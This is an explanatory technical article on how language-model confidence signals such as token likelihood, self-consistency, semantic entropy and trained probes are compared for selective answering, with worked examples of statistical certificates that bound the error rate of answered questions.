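# Which language-model confidence signals allow the most answers at a certified error rate

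## Selective answering and the confidence signals it can use

In selective answering, a language model answers some questions and declines the rest. Researchers usually call this selective prediction, and the idea dates back at least to 1970, when C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in pattern recognition. It matters again because a language model will write a fluent reply to nearly any question, and a wrong reply can look exactly like a right one. A clinic might well prefer a system that answers six of every ten questions and is seldom wrong to one that answers all ten and gets three wrong.

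The machinery has few parts. The model produces an answer. A separate procedure attaches a number to that answer, the *confidence signal* or *score*, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. If the score reaches a *threshold*, the system returns the answer. Below the threshold it abstains, with an "I don't know" or a referral to a person. The score need not be a probability. Only the order of the answers matters, so a threshold of 0.9 on one scale does the same job as a threshold of 17 on another if the same answers lie above it. (Many papers work with uncertainty scores, which run the other way. A minus sign turns one into the other.)

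Setting the threshold requires a *calibration set* of questions like the future ones, with each of the model's answers already marked right or wrong. The user also chooses an *error target*, α, the highest error rate they will accept. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) use the simplest method, choosing the most permissive threshold that keeps the error rate among the answered calibration questions at or below α.

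That recipe carries no guarantee, since the calibration questions may happen to be kind ones. A *certificate* allows for luck by using a statistical upper bound on the error rate in place of the observed rate. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, write the guarantee as

Pr( R(t) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ

where R(t) is the true error rate among the questions that the system answers at threshold t, and δ is the *failure probability*. They set δ to 0.05. If one could draw the calibration set again and again, at most one draw in twenty would lead to a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target.

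The guarantee holds for any score that its designer fixed before looking at the calibration labels, even an uninformative one. But with an uninformative score, the system can usually keep its error rate down only by declining nearly every question. So the useful way to compare scores is by how many questions each lets the system answer at the same certified error rate.

### Two error rates and two ways to count answers

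Papers in this field certify two different error rates and report two different yields, which are not interchangeable. Suppose a model faces 100 questions and would get 30 wrong if it answered them all, so its *base error rate* μ is 30%. With a threshold, it answers 50 of them, 45 correctly and 5 wrongly.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: share of all questions answered | 50 / 100 | 50% |
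| Selective risk: error rate among the answered questions | 5 / 50 | 10% |
| Answered-and-wrong rate: share of all questions both answered and wrong | 5 / 100 | 5% |
| Power: share of the model's correct answers kept | 45 / 70 | 64% |

A user with a 5% target would accept this system on its answered-and-wrong rate and reject it on its selective risk. COIN certifies selective risk, under the name "false discovery rate". Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, certify the answered-and-wrong rate: their loss is 1 when the system answers and errs, and 0 when it answers correctly or abstains. The answered-and-wrong rate equals coverage times selective risk, so it is never the larger of the two error rates, and abstaining makes it easier to meet. Taken to an extreme, a system that answers one question in twenty and gets every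 one of them wrong still meets a 5% target of this kind. (Their basic guarantee also holds on average over calibration sets, where COIN's holds with probability 1 − δ. They derive high-probability versions too.)

Power is the share of the model's correct answers that the system returns, while coverage is the share of all questions it answers. A perfect confidence score for this model would let the system return exactly the 70 correct answers, for a power of 100% and a coverage of 70%. Power is therefore useful for ranking scores across models, because it removes the model's own ability from the comparison. But power alone doesn't show how many questions will go unanswered, since a model that is right on 10 questions in 100 can have a power of 100% and a coverage of 10%. COIN's reported figures also depend on how often the threshold worked, because COIN averages power over 100 trials and enters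 a zero for any trial in which the error rate on the test questions exceeds the target.

### The risk–coverage curve and AUROC

Moving the threshold from strict to lax traces a *risk–coverage curve*, which plots selective risk against coverage. With a good score, the curve stays near zero until coverage is high, then rises to the base error rate at full coverage. A random score gives a flat line at the base error rate.

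Most papers instead summarize the ranking with a single number, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

AUROC and coverage at a given target can rank two confidence scores in opposite orders. Suppose two scores rank the same 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong. Score A puts three wrong answers at the top, then all 70 right ones, then the other 27 wrong ones, for an AUROC of 27/30, or 0.90. Score B puts 35 right answers at the top and shuffles the rest, for an AUROC of 0.75. At a target of 5% selective risk, A allows far more answers than B, 73 with three errors (4.1%) against about 39. At a target of 2%, A allows none, because its selective risk is at least 4.1% at every threshold, while B still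 allows its top 35, which are all right. These counts leave out the safety margin that a certificate needs, which would reduce coverage for both scores.

Several other summaries of the curve are common. The *area under the risk–coverage curve* averages selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better. Phillips and colleagues report how far this area exceeds that of a perfect ranking. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, plot accuracy against the share of questions rejected and take the area under that curve, so higher is better. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, rescale a similar area into a *prediction rejection ratio*, which divides the score's gain over random rejection by the gain of a perfect ranking, so 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. All of these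 averages include thresholds that a user with a strict target would never choose. Phillips and colleagues add a more practical measure, the *target calibration error*, the average gap between the target and the selective risk on test questions, over targets from 5% to 30%.

### Token likelihood

The signals can be compared using one example. A user asks for the capital of Australia, and the system *samples* ten answers, meaning it runs the model ten times with some randomness in its word choice. Seven runs give Canberra, two give Sydney and one gives Melbourne. The system returns Canberra.

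The cheapest signal needs none of those repeats. A language model writes one *token* at a time (a word or a piece of one), drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. *Token likelihood* reads confidence off these probabilities. For an answer s to a question x, the probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

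log p(s | x) = Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, x)

Suppose "Canberra" takes two tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9. The summed log-likelihood is −0.33, which corresponds to a probability of 0.72. The *length-averaged* version divides the sum by the number of tokens, giving −0.16, which corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of 0.85.

The choice between joint and average probability hardly matters for a two-token answer. With ten tokens at 0.85 each, the average is 0.85 but the joint probability is only 0.20, so a threshold on the joint probability would reject a longer answer for its length alone. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues object to sequence probabilities for this reason. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that averaging assumes uncertainty does not grow with length, which is only sometimes about right. Where the reference answers are short, a long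 reply may be more likely to be wrong. They trace the averaged form to work by Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales in 2020 and remark that its empirical success has little theory behind it. The use of probability as a confidence signal comes from image and text classifiers, where the probability of the predicted class has long been the standard confidence score.

On multiple-choice questions, the options are known in advance, so a confidence score can compare them. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) computes the likelihood of every option, rescales the results so that they sum to one, and takes the largest share as the confidence. A *margin* subtracts the second-largest share from the largest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, list this measure as "best-versus-second-best". Shares of 0.48, 0.47 and 0.05 have the same maximum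 as shares of 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, but the margins are 0.01 and 0.22. In free text, *NoisyCoconut* (2026) notes, the space of possible responses is effectively unbounded, so using a margin there requires computing it for each token and choosing how to combine the results.

Token likelihood requires no extra model calls, because the model has already computed the probabilities. However, the provider must reveal them. The signal typically fails by mixing uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about facts. When a model splits its probability between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", each phrasing gets only part of the total, so the score understates the model's confidence in the answer.

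### Self-consistency

Comparing several samples avoids the wording problem if there is a way to tell when two answers agree. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced *self-consistency* in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* as a way to raise accuracy. They had a model write out many separate lines of reasoning for one problem, then took a majority vote over the final answers. In a side experiment on grade-school mathematics, they found that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer correlated with accuracy, and they proposed that share as an estimate of uncertainty. In the Canberra case, the share is 7/10, or 0.7.

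Implementations differ in which answer they check. The original method returns the majority answer. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) returns the *greedy* answer, produced by always picking the most likely next token, and counts how many of eight responses, including the greedy one, match it. If the greedy answer to the capital question had been Sydney, the original method would still give Canberra a score of about 0.7, while the 2026 method would give Sydney a low score.

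Exact matching works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but for sentences the system needs a way to judge whether two answers agree. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues ask the language model whether two of its responses match, and they use the number of matches as the score (each "Canberra" response has six matches). If the model compares every pair, the number of extra calls grows with the square of the number of samples. If it compares only the greedy answer with the others, the number of calls grows in proportion to the number of samples.

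The signal needs only text, so it works with any hosted model, but the user pays for every sample. Wang and colleagues drew 40 per question in their self-consistency experiments and suggest that 5 or 10 give most of the gain in accuracy. The samples must also be drawn at a *temperature* above zero. At zero, the model always chooses its most likely token, so every sample is the same and every answer scores 1.

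A deeper weakness of every signal built on samples is that it cannot detect a misconception the model learned in training and repeats every time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, distinguish such consistent errors from arbitrary ones, which repeated sampling can expose. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one, depending only on the random seed. A model that had learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia would give that answer in all ten samples and score 1.

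### Semantic entropy

Self-consistency looks only at the share of the winning answer. A split of seven to three and a split of seven, one, one and one both score 0.7, though the second shows more scatter. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced *semantic entropy* in 2023 to measure the whole spread, over meanings instead of strings of words. The procedure has three steps: sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy of the distribution over groups,

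SE(x) = − Σ꜀ p(c | x) log p(c | x)

where p(c | x) is the total probability of all the answers in group c.

In their example, a model gives Paris a probability of 0.5, Rome 0.4 and London 0.1, so the entropy is 0.94 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of Rome, the entropy over strings is still 0.94 nats. Grouping the answers by meaning gives Paris a probability of 0.9 and lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

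Kuhn and colleagues group answers by *entailment*, treating two answers as having the same meaning if each implies the other in the context of the question. They test this with a small language model trained to classify pairs of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction. It agreed with hand labels about 93% of the time on one set of questions and 96% on another. Ten samples make 45 pairs, but the number of comparisons is usually lower because a new answer needs checking against only one member of each existing group. The classifier also needs far less compute than the main model, so sampling accounts for most of the compute.

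The original version needs token probabilities to work out p(c | x). Farquhar and colleagues later used a discrete version that replaces them with the share of samples in each group, so that text alone is enough. On the Canberra answers it gives

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats

on a scale that runs from 0, when all ten agree, to 2.30, when all ten differ. The two splits that self-consistency could not tell apart come out at 0.61 and 0.94.

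Papers calculate "semantic entropy" in different ways. The estimator in the 2023 paper averages −log p(c | x) over the groups with equal weight, while Vashurin and colleagues weight each group by its share of the samples. For the Canberra proportions, equal weighting gives 1.42 and weighting by share gives 0.80. The two formulas can rank questions differently, so a coverage figure for one may not apply to the other.

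Semantic entropy has two failures particular to it. First, it can group answers too finely. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about the launch of a television service where some samples gave the year and others the full date, and the method treated the model as uncertain. Second, it measures what Lin and colleagues call *uncertainty*, a property of the question, rather than *confidence*, a property of one answer to it. If the system had returned Melbourne, the entropy would still be 0.80, but the share of samples in agreement would have dropped to 0.1.

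### Similarity-graph scores

Grouping requires a yes-or-no decision about whether each pair of answers is the same, but some answers are only partly similar. Lin and colleagues give the example of "Olympia" and "Greece" as answers to a question about which city had Zeus as its patron god. Their 2023 method keeps the degrees of similarity by building a graph in which each sampled answer is a node and each link is weighted by the similarity between two answers, from 0 to 1.

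The simplest score in this family is the *number of groups*, which Kuhn and colleagues had already used in their experiments. It is 3 for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, and it would still be 3 if the answers were split eight, one and one.

The *degree* of an answer is the sum of its similarities to all the sampled answers, including itself. With yes-or-no similarity, each Canberra answer has degree 7, each Sydney answer 2 and the Melbourne answer 1. The confidence in an answer is its degree divided by the number of samples k, so Canberra gets 0.7, which equals its self-consistency. The sum of all the degrees divided by k² is the mean pairwise agreement, (49 + 4 + 1)/100 = 0.54. The uncertainty score for the question is one minus that, 0.46. Some variants leave out each answer's comparison with itself. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) describes one that averages an answer's dissimilarity to the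 others, which for Canberra is 3/9.

The *eigenvalue* score turns the count of groups into a continuous quantity. Write W for the table of similarities and D for the diagonal matrix of degrees. The graph's normalised Laplacian is

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

and the score is Σ max(0, 1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ of L. A standard theorem says that the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of disconnected pieces of the graph. With yes-or-no similarity the Canberra graph has three pieces, so three eigenvalues are 0, the other seven are 1, and the score is 3. With graded similarities it can fall between whole numbers. Lin and colleagues show a question about the band of Dave Gilmore and Roger Waters where ten answers score slightly above 2, and another about the death of the singer Kathleen Ferrier where ten answers score almost 6. They also define an *eccentricity* score, which uses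 the eigenvectors of L to place the answers in space and measures how far each lies from the centre.

These scores need only text from the main model. Computing them requires k samples and a full table of comparisons, but once the table is built, each score takes very little extra computation. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as a reason to combine them, since semantic entropy and the graph scores all use the same table.

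The measure used to fill the table matters a good deal. Word overlap is quick to compute but ignores word order and negation. An entailment model does better, but it offers two natural measures, whether one answer implies the other and whether it contradicts the other, and these can give opposite results. When asked why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, one model gave ten mostly poor answers, including "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". Hardly any of these contradict each other, so the contradiction-based score indicated low uncertainty, but hardly any imply each other either, so the entailment-based score indicated high uncertainty.

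### Stated confidence and self-evaluation

A system can also ask the model how confident it is. *Stated confidence* is a figure the model writes down, such as "90%", and papers usually call it verbalized confidence. Kuhn and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by another Lin, Stephanie, and her co-authors with training models to describe their confidence in words. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues studied how to get such figures by prompting alone. Vashurin and colleagues list several variants. The model may give its answer and a number in one reply, which needs no extra call, or give the number in a second turn, which needs one. It may also offer several guesses with a probability for each, or choose from a list of phrases that the experimenter has mapped to numbers.

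The method works with any model that follows instructions, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* uses it by default because it is simple and popular. Its best-known fault is overconfidence, but this does limited harm to selective answering, which depends only on the order of the scores. If a model writes 95% on questions it gets right 70% of the time and 90% on questions it gets right half the time, its scores are still usable. The harm occurs when it writes 95% for both groups, because the scores then can't be used to tell the groups apart.

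*Self-evaluation* puts the question in a form that yields a finer number. The system shows the model the question together with the model's own answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads off the probability of the token "True":

score = p("True" | question, answer)

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced this form of self-evaluation in 2022, and papers often label it P(True). It takes one extra call and access to token probabilities. Without that access, a system can make many calls and count how often the reply is "True". The version Farquhar and colleagues tested also shows the model alternative answers it has brainstormed and a few worked examples, so it needs samples and a little labelled data. One obvious worry is that the same network produces both the answer and the verdict, so a model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia has no separate source from which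 to correct itself. Vashurin and colleagues suspect that small models can't detect the gaps in their own knowledge well enough for self-evaluation to work.

### Trained probes

The last kind of signal bypasses the output. While a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and a *trained probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict correctness from them. The one that Phillips and colleagues use is a logistic regression,

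score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the vector of activations and the weights w and b come from fitting the formula to questions on which someone has already marked the model's answers right or wrong. It follows a design from the same 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues that introduced self-evaluation. Their probe reads the activations for the prompt, so the score exists before the model has written a word. Like semantic entropy, it therefore rates the question and not the particular answer.

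A probe adds almost no computation to the original call at run time, but it requires open access to the model's internals and a set of training labels, which should be separate from the calibration set. It can in principle catch consistent errors, because it learns from whether past answers were correct, not from how much they varied. It also learns whatever happens to correlate with correctness in its training questions. Farquhar and colleagues found that a probe of this kind performed worse on a different set of questions from the one used to train it. This is a weakness in a signal meant for new questions, although a certificate already requires the calibration questions to resemble future ones.

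A hybrid method, the *semantic entropy probe*, is trained to predict from the model's activations whether semantic entropy would be high or low. It needs no sampling at run time and no correctness labels, but it misses the same kind of errors that semantic entropy does.

### Costs, and scores that take only a few values

The table sets the signals side by side for ten samples. The values for the graph scores assume yes-or-no similarity.

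| Signal | Access | Model calls beyond the answer itself | Canberra example | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token likelihood | Token probabilities | None | 0.72 summed, 0.85 averaged | Continuous |
| Self-consistency | Text | About ten | 0.7 | 10 |
| Number of groups | Text | About ten, plus comparisons | 3 | 10 |
| Semantic entropy, discrete | Text | About ten, plus comparisons | 0.80 nats | At most 42 |
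| Semantic entropy, original | Token probabilities | About ten, plus comparisons | Depends on the probabilities | Continuous |
| Degree and eigenvalue | Text | About ten, plus comparisons | 0.46 and 3 | Continuous if similarity is graded |
| Stated confidence | Text | None or one | Whatever the model writes | Often about ten |
| Self-evaluation | Token probabilities | One | Depends on the model | Continuous |
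| Trained probe | Activations and labels | None | Depends on the training | Continuous |

Some signals can take only a few distinct values (last column), and this limit usually gets too little attention. With ten samples, the share that agrees with the leading answer can take only ten values, and there are only 42 possible combinations of group sizes. Stated confidence can be just as coarse. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the model ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and all answers in the same class get the same score.

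Ties matter most at the highest confidence score. Suppose all ten samples agree on 120 of 200 calibration questions, and 9 of those 120 answers are wrong. The selective risk among the unanimous answers is 7.5%. A user with a 5% target can't set a stricter threshold, because no score is higher than unanimity, and lowering the threshold will rarely help. The system may have to abstain on every question, even though 111 of the unanimous answers were right. Drawing more samples breaks some of the ties. An answer that the model gives 95% of the time has a 60% chance of appearing in all of ten samples and a 13% chance of appearing in all of forty. However, an error that the model repeats every time will still get the highest score.

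Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues break ties with less computation. They ask the model, in a single query, how many of the other samples match a given one, then average the possible counts, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. The result can take any value between zero and the number of samples, but computing it again requires token probabilities. In Phillips and colleagues' data for one small model, Qwen3 4B, many right and wrong answers to trivia questions had zero semantic entropy. A trained probe gave the same answers a range of scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

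## Theory: why any score is valid and why coverage still differs

### One certificate, step by step

A certificate for selective risk can be computed by hand. Suppose a designer has 1,000 calibration questions, an error target α of 10% and a failure probability δ of 5%. Before looking at any labels, the designer fixes the score, a list of thresholds (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5) and the order of testing, which is the order listed. At each threshold, the designer counts the accepted answers, n, and the wrong ones among them, k.

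The observed rate k/n could be low by luck, so the test uses an upper bound. The *Clopper–Pearson bound*, which dates from 1934, is the value U that solves

P( Bin(n, U) ≤ k ) = δ

where Bin(n, U) is the number of errors in n independent answers that each have probability U of being wrong. Any true error rate above U would produce so few errors less than 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues compute it in one step, as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. A threshold passes if U is at most α. At the first failure the designer stops and keeps the last threshold that passed.

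| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 6.2% | Pass |
| 0.8 | 200 | 9 | 4.5% | 7.7% | Pass |
| 0.7 | 300 | 19 | 6.3% | 9.2% | Pass |
| 0.6 | 400 | 33 | 8.3% | 10.9% | Fail, stop |
| 0.5 | 500 | 55 | 11.0% | – | Not tested |

The deployed system uses a threshold of 0.7 and answers about 30% of questions. Without the safety margin, the designer would have chosen 0.6, and the system would have answered 40%. But a system with a true error rate of 10% would make 33 or fewer errors in 400 answers about 14% of the time, which is more risk than δ allows.

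Leaving out the margin predictably makes the system miss its target error rate more often. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tested this on a task where GPT-4 predicted which of two summaries people prefer. When they set the threshold from the observed error rate alone, the system met its target in 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

### Why the proof needs nothing from the score

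The guarantee rests on two steps. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) lays out the first clearly. At a fixed threshold t, every question is declined, answered correctly, or answered wrongly. If the questions are drawn independently from one source, and the model, score and threshold are all fixed, the probability of each outcome is the same for every question. Each answered question is therefore wrong with probability R(t), independently of the rest, so the number of wrong answers, k, among n answered questions follows a binomial distribution with n trials. This holds for any score, whether semantic entropy or the number of letters in the question, because the score only determines which questions are answered.

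(Dong and Shinnou state their assumption as exchangeability, meaning that the order of the questions carries no information. Their proof uses independence, which is a stronger condition, and the binomial step fails without it.)

The second step corrects for testing several thresholds. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each threshold as a hypothesis, "the error rate here exceeds α", and rejects it if the bound falls below α. *Fixed-sequence testing* tests the thresholds in a set order and stops at the first hypothesis it cannot reject. Let t† be the first threshold in the order whose true error rate exceeds α. It depends on the model, the score and the population of questions, not on which questions are in the calibration set. The scan can return a threshold whose true error rate exceeds α only if it rejects the hypothesis at t†, which happens with probability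 at most δ. This limit holds however many thresholds are on the list.

Jung and colleagues justify the scan by noting that the error rate tends to rise as the threshold falls. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, proves that the guarantee doesn't depend on this trend. A local rise in the error rate can stop the scan early and reduce coverage, but it cannot make the certificate false.

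The alternative to a fixed order is the *Bonferroni correction*, which tests each of K thresholds at level δ/K and then takes the loosest one that passes. In the worked example, each test would run at 1%, so the bound at 0.7 would rise to 10.4% and fail, and coverage would drop from 30% to 20%. Dong and Shinnou's theorem uses this correction, but their printed algorithm does not. The algorithm tests every calibration score as a threshold at the full δ and continues after a failure, so the theorem does not cover it.

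None of this protects against calibration questions that differ from future ones, or against wrong labels, which the binomial count takes at face value.

### Choosing among several scores

The proof fails if the calibration labels help to choose the score. Suppose a designer runs the scan for ten signals on one calibration set and deploys the signal that answers most. Each scan has up to a 5% chance of certifying a bad threshold, so the chance that at least one does could be as high as 50%, and the designer is more likely to choose a signal that the labels favored by chance. If the ten scans were independent and each had the full 5% chance, a formula in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) would put the overall chance at 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Scores computed on the same questions tend to benefit from the same chance variation,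 which usually lowers the overall chance, but by no guaranteed amount.

One remedy is to run each scan at δ/10. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that once a procedure has controlled the chance of any false certification, the user may pick freely among the certified settings, even by reusing the same data. This correction requires moderately more data. At a 10% target, the smallest error-free set of accepted answers that can pass grows from 29 to 51 with ten candidate scores, and to 73 with a hundred.

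The other remedy is to split the labelled questions, choose the score on one part and certify it on the other. Kotte shows that this also works for a score that combines several signals, as long as the combining formula comes from separate data. Tuning the layer a probe reads, the number of samples or the wording of the prompt that asks for a confidence figure on the calibration labels also amounts to trying several scores, so it needs the same precaution.

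### How many accepted answers a target needs

With no errors among n accepted answers, the Clopper–Pearson test passes when (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. At δ = 0.05, that takes at least 29 accepted answers for a 10% target, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. One error raises these minimums to 46, 93 and 473, and two errors raise them to 61, 124 and 628. Only accepted answers count towards the minimums, so a system that answers 30% of its questions needs about 1,000 labelled questions to reach the 299 accepted answers for a 1% target, and all 299 must be correct.

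The exact binomial bound works only when every answer is either right or wrong. Some tasks allow partial credit, such as extracting the names from a news article, where a model may find four out of five. Kotte compares three other bounds for losses between 0 and 1.

The *Hoeffding bound* adds a margin that depends only on the number of accepted answers. In Dong and Shinnou's one-sided form it is

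U = R̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

where R̂ is the observed average loss. The *empirical Bernstein bound* uses the observed variance σ̂² as well, so the margin shrinks when the losses are nearly all alike:

U = R̂ + √( 2σ̂² ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The *betting* test replaces the bound with an imaginary gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the error rate is below α. Each answer with loss r multiplies the wealth by 1 + κ(α − r). The gambler chooses the stake κ using only earlier answers. If the true error rate is α or more, the bets are at best fair, so the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, and reaching it counts as a pass. Kotte caps the stake at 0.5. At that stake and a 10% target, a right answer multiplies the wealth by 1.05 and a wrong one by 0.55, so one mistake cancels about twelve right answers.

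These formulas give very different minimum sizes for an error-free set at δ = 0.05:

| Bound | Target 10% | Target 5% | Target 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| Betting, stake capped at 0.5 | 63 | 123 | 602 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 88 | 174 | 862 |
| Hoeffding | 150 | 600 | 14,979 |

Kotte's experiments agree with this ranking at strict targets. Over 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets from 5% to 20%, the Hoeffding bound certified 51, Bernstein 72 and betting 80. The *Hoeffding–Bentkus* test, which is close to the exact binomial test and also handles partial credit, certified 94. At looser targets, Bernstein's last term loosens its bound too much. With a target of 30%, Hoeffding certified 42 of 179 combinations, betting 41 and Bernstein 35. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the Clopper–Pearson bound is never looser than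 Hoeffding's, so a paper that certifies such answers with Hoeffding understates the coverage its scores could have reached.

Minimum sizes also affect where the scan should start. A very strict threshold accepts so few answers that no test can pass, so a scan starting there would stop immediately. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore skip thresholds with fewer than 25 accepted answers. In their image-classification experiment, with a 15% target and δ = 0.1, a set of 25 passes with up to one error. Kotte skips thresholds with fewer than 20, also at δ = 0.1, but at a 10% target his three main tests require 49, 71 and 150 error-free answers. If the first eligible threshold accepts 30 answers, all three tests fail and the scan ends, however good the score is. Kotte's minimum therefore handicaps finely graded scores unless their values bunch near the top, while a coarse score such as self-consistency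 may start with several hundred unanimous answers. This difference could affect his comparison of signals.

(There is a smaller wrinkle. Kotte treats the list of eligible thresholds as fixed by conditioning on the calibration scores. Given its score, though, each answer has its own chance of being wrong, so the error count is no longer exactly binomial. Choosing the starting threshold on separate questions, which need no labels, avoids the problem.)

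### Bounding the answered-and-wrong rate on average

*Conformal risk control* gives a different kind of guarantee, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues build on it. It bounds an expected loss. For the answered-and-wrong rate, the designer chooses the laxest threshold at which

(k + 1) / (N + 1) ≤ α

where N is the number of calibration questions, declined ones included, and k is the number both answered and wrong. With 1,000 questions and a 10% target, k may be as high as 99. A Clopper–Pearson test of the same rate at δ = 0.05 would allow only 84. The difference is the price of a promise that holds for 95% of calibration sets instead of on average. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) spells out, the average runs over both the calibration data and the future question, so any one calibration set may give a threshold that overshoots the target.

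The extra 1 in the formula counts the future question as a wrong answer, so the chosen threshold is at least as strict as the one the designer would choose if they knew all N + 1 labels. A stricter threshold cannot turn an abstention into an error, so the expected loss stays within α. This proof also holds for any score.

In the worked example, 55 of the 500 answers above the 0.5 threshold are wrong, well under 99. With the same data and score, conformal risk control would therefore allow answers to more than half the questions at a 10% target, compared with 30% under the certificate for selective risk.

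The method does not carry over to selective risk. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) writes selective risk as a loss of 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and α for an abstention. The average loss is at most α exactly when selective risk is. Raising the threshold past a wrong answer lowers this loss, but raising it past a right answer increases it. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that when losses can either rise or fall as the threshold rises, the true risk may come arbitrarily close to its maximum. It proposes replacing each question's loss with the highest value it takes at any stricter threshold, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives the resulting formula. This replacement is useless for selective risk because it gives every right answer a loss of α, the same as an abstention, so a single wrong answer pushes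 the average above α.

Angelopoulos instead measures how far the threshold moves when one calibration question is removed. If it moves by at most K places in the ranking, the expected selective risk is at most

α + 2 max(α, 1 − α) E[K] / (N + 1)

With 1,000 questions, a 10% target and an average K of 3, the excess is about half a percentage point. The score does matter for this guarantee, because K tends to be small when the score ranks answers well and can be large when the running error rate stays close to α. On the ImageNet image-classification dataset, with 1,000 calibration images, he estimated the excess at 0.6 points. The uncorrected method's accuracy was just below its 90% target, while the high-probability certificate was clearly more cautious and varied more from one calibration set to the next.

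Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, use a guarantee that holds only in the limit of an infinitely large calibration set. At a 15% target error rate, their method answered 46.2% of the questions in one test and 58.7% in another, about 6 and 7 percentage points more than with a Hoeffding bound. Hoeffding is the loosest of the usual bounds at such targets, so an exact binomial bound would probably have achieved some of that gain with a guarantee that holds for any calibration set size.

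### The abstention floor

Even with unlimited calibration data, a model that errs more often than the target allows must abstain. Let c be the coverage. The wrong answers among the answered questions make up at most αc of all questions. The declined questions can contain at most 1 − c more, if the model would have got every one of them wrong. Together these must account for the base error rate:

μ ≤ αc + (1 − c)

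Rearranging gives c ≤ (1 − μ)/(1 − α), so the system must decline at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its questions. With μ = 0.30 and α = 0.10, this floor is 0.20/0.90, or 22%, and coverage cannot exceed 78%. A perfect ranking reaches that limit. Out of 100 questions it answers the 70 that the model gets right and then about 8 of the wrong ones, until errors make up 10% of the answers.

A random ranking answers nothing, because 30% of the accepted answers are wrong at every threshold. The answered-and-wrong rate is much more forgiving:

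| Coverage at μ = 30% and a 10% target | Selective risk | Answered-and-wrong rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking | 78% | 80% |
| Random ranking | 0% | 33% |

The choice of signal can therefore change coverage by up to 78 percentage points in one column and 47 in the other. Two papers that compare the same signals may disagree on how much the signal matters only because they certify different error rates.

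Kotte splits the abstention that a score requires into three parts: the floor, the *dispersion gap* and the *ordering gap*. The dispersion gap is the abstention above the floor that even a perfect ranking needs when errors are spread thinly over many answers. For example, if losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average loss is 0.5. At a target of 0.25, the floor is one third, but a perfect ranking has to decline half the answers, so the dispersion gap is one sixth. The ordering gap is the remainder, which arises because the score ranks the answers imperfectly. When answers are simply right or wrong, the dispersion gap is always zero, so all abstention above the floor comes from imperfect ranking.

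Kotte's split assumes the designer knows the true error rates, so a certificate adds one more part, the safety margin. Suppose the true selective risk of the score in the worked example reaches 10% at 45% coverage, and μ is 30%. The system abstains on 70% of questions. Of those 70 percentage points, the floor accounts for 22, the ordering gap for 33, and the safety margin and threshold spacing for 15. More calibration data shrinks only the last 15 points. With 10,000 questions instead of 1,000 and the same error rates, the 0.6 threshold would accept 4,000 answers with 330 wrong, the bound would be about 9.0%, and the threshold would pass. Reducing the other 55 points would take a better score or a better model.

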